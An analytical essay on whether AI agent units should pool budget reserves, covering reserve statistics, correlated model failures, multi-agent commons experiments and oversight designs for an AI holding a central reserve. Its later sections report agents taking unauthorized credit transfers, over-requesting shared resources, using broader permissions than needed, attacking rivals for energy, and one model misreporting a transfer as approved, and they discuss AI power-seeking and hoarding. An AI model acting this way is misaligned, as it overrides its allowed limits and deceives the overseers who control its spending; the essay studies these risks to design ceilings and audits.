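An agent with a generous budget usually leaves most of the extra unspent. If sixteen AI units each hold such a budget, the leftovers add up, and a company may hope to hold less by keeping one central reserve instead. Whether it succeeds depends on four amounts:

total held = reserve needed + inflation of requests + money kept for rescues − money returned.

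Inflation is the amount the centre adds because units ask for more than they need, and rescue money is the amount it keeps ready for units that overspend. Surplus that a unit returns to the centre lowers the total only if it leaves the reserve or replaces part of the next quarter's funding, because money the centre keeps is still part of the reserve.

The evidence for these amounts is uneven, and some of it comes only from human organizations.

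| Part of the sum | Measured in AI systems | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve needed | How much token use varies, and how often models share errors | How closely different units' spending rises and falls together |
| Inflation | Agents ask for too much in small experiments with shared resources | How far a unit would exaggerate a known need |
| Rescues | Little so far | Units that expect a rescue overspend, as Swedish towns did |
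| Returns | Agents leave most of a larger budget unused | Units rush to spend money they are about to lose, as US agencies do |

### Three cases

The sixteen units' needs are now for computing, measured in thousands of dollars per quarter, and each has a standard deviation of 10. The first two cases use the earlier results for a 95% service level, the first with independent needs and the second with a correlation of 0.3. The third case keeps the correlation of 0.3, but every unit overstates the margin it needs by 50%, and the centre believes them.

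| Case | Reserve needed | Added by inflation | Central total | Separate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent needs, honest requests | 66 | 0 | 66 | 263 |
| Correlated needs, honest requests | 154 | 0 | 154 | 263 |
| Correlated needs, margins inflated by 50% | 154 | 77 | 231 | 263 |

These totals leave out rescues and returns. In the third case, the centre saves only 32, so keeping the equivalent of two units' margins ready for rescues would use up the whole saving.

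For n units with correlation r, the central reserve is as large as the separate margins when units inflate their margins by

1/√(r + (1 − r)/n) − 1.

Sixteen units would have to exaggerate their safety margins by 300% to cancel the savings from pooling if their needs are independent, and by 71% if the correlation is 0.3. Both are large exaggerations. But units can also exaggerate their expected needs, and pooling doesn't reduce that part of a request. The last column below assumes that each unit expects to need 100.

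| Correlation | Central reserve | Inflation of margins that cancels the saving | Inflation of expected needs that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 300% | 12.3% |
| 0.3 | 154 | 71% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 192 | 37% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 223 | 18% | 2.5% |

If the correlation between units' needs is 0.3, the saving from pooling reserves disappears when every unit asks for 107 but expects to need 100. A centre should therefore check units' expected needs more carefully than their safety margins.

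The comparison slightly favours local control, because it assumes that units never pad the margins they hold themselves. If they pad them by 20%, the separate reserves total 316, and units would have to inflate their margins under central control by 105% for the central total to be as large.

Bai and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate their own token use, so AI units may also ask for too little, even when their requests are honest. If each of the sixteen units forecasts 90 and needs 100 on average, together they overspend by 160, more than the entire central reserve of 154.

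### Do copies of a model run short together?

Sixteen units that run on one model share its weaknesses, provider and price. There is good evidence that even different models tend to fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

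Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. A firm that buys from several AI companies may therefore get less protection than it expects, and that protection may shrink as models improve.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports correlations between models' errors, which are easier to compare with the r in the formula. Among 15 models, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. On the mixed set, it was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. If units' needs were correlated to the same degree, sixteen units would need a central reserve of about 197 with models from one family and about 185, only about 6% less, with models from different families.

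However, a shared weakness raises spending only if agents keep trying when they fail, and there is some evidence that they do. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved 230 of the 500 programming problems, and all eight failed on 100. The models generally used more tokens on the problems that none of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

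But sixteen units seldom work on the same problem, and even repeated runs of one problem vary a lot in the resources they use. Both facts should lower the correlation between units' needs, perhaps to well below 0.46.

Causes outside the tasks, such as a change of model, may matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems, so a company that moves all its units to a new model changes all their needs at once. If the new model uses 10% more, sixteen units that each expected to need 100 will together need another 160.

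A shared connection can fail too. *HiveMind* (2026) describes eleven agents that used one API key, the credential a provider uses to identify and bill a customer. Three of them crashed, which wasted about 135,000 tokens. The other eight finished because they happened to stagger their requests.

An average correlation can also hide rare events that hit every unit. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all failed on 5.2%, while a standard model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%. The finding rests on only 17 problems, but such events matter for a reserve. Suppose the sixteen units' needs are independent except that, in one quarter out of twenty, an outage raises every unit's need by 20. The correlation between any two units is then only 0.16, and the formula gives a central reserve of 132. During the outage, the units together need about 300 more than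 usual. Separate margins would also fail, so the sensible protection is a way to pause the agents.

### Nine copies and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how copies of one model behave when they share computing capacity. Each agent had one job and chose between two simulated servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two.

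In one version, sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received and served in the previous round. All sixteen went to the larger server. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still unserved then all went back to the larger one. The same thing happened in all 12 groups.

In the main test, nine remaining agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure. Together, the two servers could complete eight jobs. Copies of four of the five models sent nearly every request to the recovered server, left the smaller one idle and completed about six jobs. Copies of the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs.

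Each copy responded to the same information with the same probabilities, and when one response is nearly certain, all the copies give it. The copies could not see each other's choices, so they were not following one another.

The researchers then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for.

| Average jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
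|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Different numbers had little effect on GPT-6 Luna and none on Claude Haiku 5.5. Still, the result suggests that operators can partly control the correlation between copies. They can give units different information, start them at different times, or assign each one a server.

Deliberately choosing a mix of models may also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how differently they construct their responses. When groups of five voted on answers, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. This reduction is useful but leaves most shared errors in place.

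### What agents take from a common reserve

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives shared API credit as an example of a resource that agents could exhaust even though each is only doing its own job. Most experiments on this problem use natural resources. The best known is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced. Its agents share a lake, a pasture or an environment that their factories pollute, and the resource collapses if they overuse it. In the version that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes, five copies of one model decide privately each month how much to take.

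*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most GovSim groups failed to preserve the resource. The paper's own experiment is more relevant to local and central reserves, because each agent had a private battery as well as access to a shared one. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 acted as households for 24 rounds. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and produced 7.25 by day, which it could store privately or contribute to the shared reserve. That reserve started at 30 and refilled fastest when half full. The agents were told to keep their own electricity running and could not communicate.

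The agents preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed to draw from it. When their needs were 20% above the fastest possible refill, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort. The researchers calculated that a planner setting one policy for all four households could have sustained the reserve. The agents had to buy almost all their emergency electricity in the second half of the runs. More reasoning effort helped Gemini greatly but not the other two models.

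This failure happened because the agents didn't cut back, not because they exaggerated their needs. Each agent could request only what its own battery couldn't cover, and total requests in the first half averaged 21% above the fastest refill rate, close to the agents' actual needs. For a company, this means that a central reserve can't make up for a budget that is permanently below what the units need, and that a low balance doesn't prove good management, since the balance is also low when the reserve has run out.

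A second experiment did allow inflated requests. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent could request 2 to 8 units per round. If the total exceeded 20, the software multiplied every request by (20/total)².

| Each agent requests | Each receives | Total used |
|---|---|---|
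| 4 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 10 |

Under this rule, an agent that cares only about its own share should ask for 8 whatever the others do. The researchers tried three prompts, which told agents to put their own work first, to put the limit first, or to respect both. The last two reduced the excess, but no prompt eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on the cuts after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to lower theirs.

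The test was small, with three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt. It also can't show by what percentage an AI unit would inflate a known need, because the agents had no fixed need and more computing always improved their work. The 50% in the third case above is therefore an assumption.

Agents can misreport when a rule rewards it. In the 2026 paper *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents ranked the partners they wanted. Under a rule that favours those who rank a partner first, agents who misstated their preferences got better partners. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often backfired. A complicated allocation rule may therefore reduce what agents gain by misreporting, even if it doesn't make them honest.

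*Dual Exam* (2026) reports far more extreme failures in two games, where twelve agents shared a stock of 100 that could sustain withdrawals of 50 a round. Together they asked for 129 in one game and 157 in the other, and the stock was gone after the first round. The paper presents these games as examples of failure, so they do not show how agents usually behave.

Letting agents write their own rules does not guarantee that they will prevent a collapse. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. When the fishery could not feed all five, the agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down.

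An operator can enforce limits in software or check requests afterwards. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using a scoring rule that accounts for how an agent's report affects what others receive, and verifying only some outcomes. Such checks are probably most valuable when the reserve is moderately tight. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) found in a numerical model that ignoring exaggeration does the most harm at that point. If resources are very scarce, even a unit that exaggerates can't get much.

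### Idle processors, credits and cash

A central reserve of processors can waste capacity every hour, but it never accumulates, because idle processor time cannot be stored. Reserves of cash and cloud credits do accumulate.

Credits can also create a new shortage. If sixteen units each save ten processor-hours of credit and spend it all in the same hour, they will need 160 processors at once. Copies of one model might do this if they all receive the same news of a price cut.

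Pooling processor time works only if it can be reallocated quickly, because one unit's unused time can't be saved for another to use later. Money can be saved, but a unit waiting for more needs a reserve of its own in the meantime. If a unit's need builds up through independent random changes over the quarter, it needs a reserve of about 4.6 to have a 95% chance of lasting a week without help, and about 1.7 to have the same chance of lasting a day.

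| Time the centre takes to respond | Money left with the sixteen units |
|---|---|
| One week | 73 |
| One day | 28 |
| One hour | 6 |

If the centre took a week to answer requests, it would have to leave 73 with the units, which is more than the 66 a central reserve needs when the units' needs are independent. Software can approve routine requests in seconds, which gives AI units an advantage over human departments. But if several agents get stuck on hopeless tasks, their withdrawals can also empty the reserve in seconds, so a limit on each withdrawal is still worthwhile.

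Speed also does not ensure that a shared budget goes where it is most useful. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) gave six models sets of six problems, with one budget per set. Without tools, the models solved an average of 1.16 fewer problems per set than they would have with the best division of the same budget, as calculated from earlier runs on single problems. With a moderately tight budget, at least three of the models would have done better by dividing it equally. With a very tight budget, equal shares could be too small to solve any of the problems.

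Returning unused reserves automatically can matter more than pooling them. If the company adds a new reserve R every quarter and takes back a share q of whatever is left, the total settles at about R/q, because units need their expected amount on average and the whole reserve is left over in a typical quarter. A central reserve of 154 stays at 154 if the company takes back everything left over, but climbs to 309 if it takes back half. That is more than the 263 that units would hold separately with full return. To keep the central total below 263, the company has to take back at least 59% of what is left, or 88% if the units inflate their margins by 50%.

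With AI units, software can reclaim unused reserves without anyone's cooperation. It can lend a unit money or processor time for ten minutes, then take back whatever is unused unless the unit renews the loan. A unit that can get the money back within seconds loses little by returning it. But if the centre also cuts the next allocation of every unit that returns money, units have the same reason to spend their surplus that government agencies have in the last week of the fiscal year.

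## When an AI system controls the central reserve

Software can take back unused money from AI units within seconds, but somebody still has to decide how much to hold centrally, which requests to grant and when to ask for more. A company could let another AI system make these decisions. Pooling would then change who controls the money as well as how much there is.

### A smaller total and a larger balance

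When the sixteen units keep separate margins at a 95% service level, each holds $16,450 and can direct no more than that. If their needs are independent, one central reserve cuts the total by three quarters, but whoever controls it directs four times as much money as any single unit did.

| Number of reserves | Largest balance, independent needs | Total | Largest balance, correlation 0.3 | Total |
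|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen | 16 | 263 | 16 | 263 |
| Four | 33 | 132 | 45 | 181 |
| One | 66 | 66 | 154 | 154 |

The power of an AI that controls the reserve depends on the balance and on what spending the AI can approve. If each of the sixteen units expects to need 100 a quarter and the AI also approves those ordinary budgets, it directs 1,600 a quarter in addition to the reserve, so shrinking the reserve hardly reduces its power. An AI that can pay only the sixteen units, up to a fixed amount each, has little power even with a large balance.

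The possible damage also depends on whether controllers fail together. Independent controllers spread the risk, just as separate warehouses limit the loss from a fire. But dividing money among copies of one model can be worse than pooling it. If the copies run all sixteen margins and share the same flaw, they could misdirect the whole 263, while the controller of a single pool could misdirect only 66.

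### How central control could reduce hoarding

A single reserve is easier to audit than sixteen separate margins. To audit the margins, someone has to find the spare money in each one and judge whether it is a sensible precaution or padding. With a single reserve, the auditor can compare deposits, payments and the remaining balance, and will soon notice if most of the money sits idle all year.

An AI that spends money doesn't have to keep the accounts itself. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, each paid service checks the agent's remaining budget with a separate authorization service before doing any work, and records the cost afterwards. When the budget runs out, the system stops even training runs in progress. The agent can see its balance at any time but can't spend beyond it.

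Records can also show what each allocation was for. In the tool-using version of their test, Wang and colleagues instructed agents to name the problem they were about to work on, which did not count against the shared budget. The logs then showed how much of the budget each problem had used. Units that draw on a central reserve could likewise name the task each time they draw on it.

Units that trust the centre to pay have less reason to keep money of their own. AI units may not be much inclined to pad their estimates anyway. *BAGEN* found that agents' forecasts of their own budgets were systematically optimistic, and Bai and colleagues had earlier found the same for forecasts of token use.

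### How it could make hoarding worse

An AI with no desire for power could still build up a large reserve because its designers gave it a poor objective. Under the newspaper seller's rule, a shortage cost of $19 and a leftover cost of $1 give a 95% service level and a reserve of 66. If the designers mistakenly set the leftover cost at one cent, the rule gives 99.95% and a reserve of 131. If they forget the leftover cost altogether, the AI would keep asking for money, because another dollar always makes a shortage slightly less likely and no reserve is ever large enough.

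The AI could also justify a larger reserve by citing risks that nobody else can check. It could raise its reserve from 66 to 154 by claiming that the units' needs have a correlation of 0.3 instead of zero, and a few quarters of records would do little to confirm or refute that claim. Or it could ask for 300 to cover an outage that it expects once in a hundred quarters. Even if that forecast were right, there would be a 37% chance of no outage in 25 years, so a long period without one would be weak evidence against it. A human finance director can make the same claims, but an AI's forecast may depend on calculations that its managers can't follow.

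Units that have given up their own margins depend on the AI that holds the central reserve. If the AI stops paying because of an error, or because it is misaligned (it pursues a goal its designers didn't intend), any unit that has a bad week has no reserve to draw on. Managers may then hesitate to switch the AI off unless they have another way to release the money.

### Are resources useful for almost any goal?

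Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to accumulate resources even if their goals have nothing to do with resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. More computing power would help it search for moves, and money would pay for books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such drives "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them".

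The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means, including resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, more computers would help even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that act optimally for a given reward function, which assigns a value to each state of the agent's world. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping a range of options open.

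For example, an AI might be able to return a surplus, which leads to one final outcome, or keep it, which leaves a choice of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the AI values most, keeping the surplus is best in three cases out of four.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this is far from showing that AI systems will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues proved results about options and only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources. Agents also usually have several goals. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it.

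Thorstad also questions how Turner and colleagues count outcomes. They treat shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so it offers few options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent also can't leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. In the surplus example, if we split "return" into ten outcomes that differ only in the reference number on the receipt, returning the money would be best in ten cases out of thirteen. If such a split would change what an agent does, the danger is easy to remove. But if the agent would see that the ten outcomes are practically the same, counting outcomes is not much help in predicting what it will do.

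Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, modelled an agent with randomly chosen desires and found a bias toward choices that leave more choices for later, but no bias toward acquiring resources. The main reason for caution about predicting that an agent will seek resources is that they can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. Extra options can't lower the best result an agent can achieve if they take nothing to acquire and leave its existing options intact, but acquiring real resources takes time and can provoke a response.

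This objection is weaker for an AI that already holds a reserve. It doesn't have to earn or steal the money, and keeping it may cost the AI nothing unless the company charges for idle balances.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney proves that some forms of power are useful for most goals, but also that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. The argument predicts more when an agent could gain almost complete control, and relatively little when many agents compete and seeking power is risky. A reserve of 66 in an organization that spends 1,600 a quarter gives an AI system nowhere near complete control.

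For a company's reserve, these arguments matter less than the actual objective of the AI system that holds it. Somebody has told the system to prevent shortages, so its goal isn't random, and spare money serves that goal directly.

### What agents take when they are short

Few experiments have let an AI system manage a reserve to see whether the balance grows. Some related experiments test whether agents take resources they aren't allowed to use. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was running out of credits, and the agent could move some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job through an account with a higher quota than its own. Other tasks offered ways to avoid a shutdown.

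Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. About 18 of the 86 runs broke no rule, because they came from task versions that permitted the shortcut.

Agents took a shortcut that broke the rules in 4 of 210 runs when the approved procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when the researchers had blocked it. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team, so it broke a rule to finish its job but did not stockpile credits. GPT-5.5 reported its shortfall and left the task unfinished.

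Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorized transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". An auditor should therefore check an AI's reports against payment records that the AI can't edit.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI agents acquire more than a task requires, and found that they rarely did. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer on 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for unnecessary attempts to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist shutdown, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. After correction, the rate of such attempts ranged from 0% to 5.6% per model. Before correction, the rate of resource acquisition averaged 0.87%.

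The judge flagged every run in which the researchers told a model to seek power, so it could recognize obvious cases. Some of the remaining cases may also have been mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, often started tasks that nobody had given it yet. But each task lasted at most 25 turns, which left little time for extra resources to become useful. The rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on those that took five or fewer, so longer projects need a separate test.

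Agents seem more prone to using broader permissions than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that reads a whole workspace, including email. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

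The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, which accounts for part of this. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Trying something else after two failures is understandable, even though a third narrow tool was still available. *FORTIS* (2026) reports the same tendency under ordinary conditions, with agents choosing tools that covered many resources when they could have used a narrow tool several times.

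These permissions are not a stored resource, so the results are more relevant to an AI's power to direct a reserve than to the reserve's size. An AI that needs to make one payment might ask for access to the whole account.

Simulations of scarcity have produced more dramatic behaviour, but they are weaker evidence. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent to take its energy in 83.3% of trials under extreme scarcity, but in only 16.7% when the researchers described the situation as a game. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition. Several other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the researchers told every agent that its main goal was to survive by maintaining its personal power, so the experiment can't show whether agents seek power without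 being told to.

### Budgets that agents left unspent

Agents often finish with much of their budget unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days to answer a research question. One used just over a third of its token budget and the other about 40%. Experts who had studied the same questions rejected both papers, partly because the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the low token use wasn't a sign of efficiency.

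Low use of a budget can also reflect good choices. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 95 runs in which coding agents used less than a quarter of their computing budget. All completed the full 40 experiments by using methods that needed less computing, although runs that used more tended to score higher. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents called outside software far more often on harder tasks, but the number of calls changed little with the stated allowance.

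These results are evidence against the idea that agents use up whatever they get. They provide little evidence about hoarding, because the agents had no later task to save for. A better test of hoarding would have an agent run a reserve for many simulated quarters, let it carry money forward, and check whether the balance grew beyond what the units' needs could justify.

### Four ways to limit the holder

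| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Failure it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person holds the reserve | An AI with a bad objective moves the money | The person hoards or has favourites | If answers take a day, units must keep about 28 themselves |
| An AI recommends and a person releases | Payments to the wrong place | The AI recommends too few payments | The same wait, unless the person answers at once |
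| A ceiling, with automatic return of any excess | The balance keeps growing | Bad payments below the ceiling | More shortages if the ceiling is too low |
| Four independent reserves | One error affects every unit | An error that all four holders share | 66 more in total if needs are independent, 27 more if the correlation is 0.3 |

Human approval of payments does not prevent hoarding, because an AI can keep a large balance by recommending few payments. The person approving payments therefore needs to see the requests the AI turned down, and units need a way to appeal. An appeal process may also make units less likely to take from the reserve without permission. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of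 the policy worked equally well.

Approval also takes time. If sixteen units each make ten requests a day and each request takes three minutes to check, one person spends eight hours a day on approvals and will probably stop reading them carefully. If the AI can make small payments by itself and refers only 5% of requests, the checking takes 24 minutes a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging strict permissions by how often they block legitimate actions and how much delay and work they cause, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

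A ceiling is probably the best first step, because it limits accumulation directly and doesn't slow down ordinary payments. Somebody other than the AI has to set it, and separate software should enforce it, as in *RSIGym*. The ceiling also has to cover money the AI has moved elsewhere, for example into prepaid computing credits. An AI that requests a higher ceiling should have to supply data and calculations that a person or another system can reproduce.

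A ceiling set for independent needs will be too low if those needs are correlated. It also doesn't limit total spending. An AI with a ceiling of 66 and a full refill every quarter can still spend 264 in a year, so the company also needs a limit on payments.

Dividing the reserve among four holders requires less extra reserve when the units' needs are correlated, because pooling saves less in that case. With a correlation of 0.3, four reserves together hold 18% more than a single reserve, and the largest balance falls from 154 to 45. But four copies of one model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake, so the holders should use different models or answer to different people. They can recover some of the benefit of pooling by lending to one another, and each loan then needs a second holder's consent.
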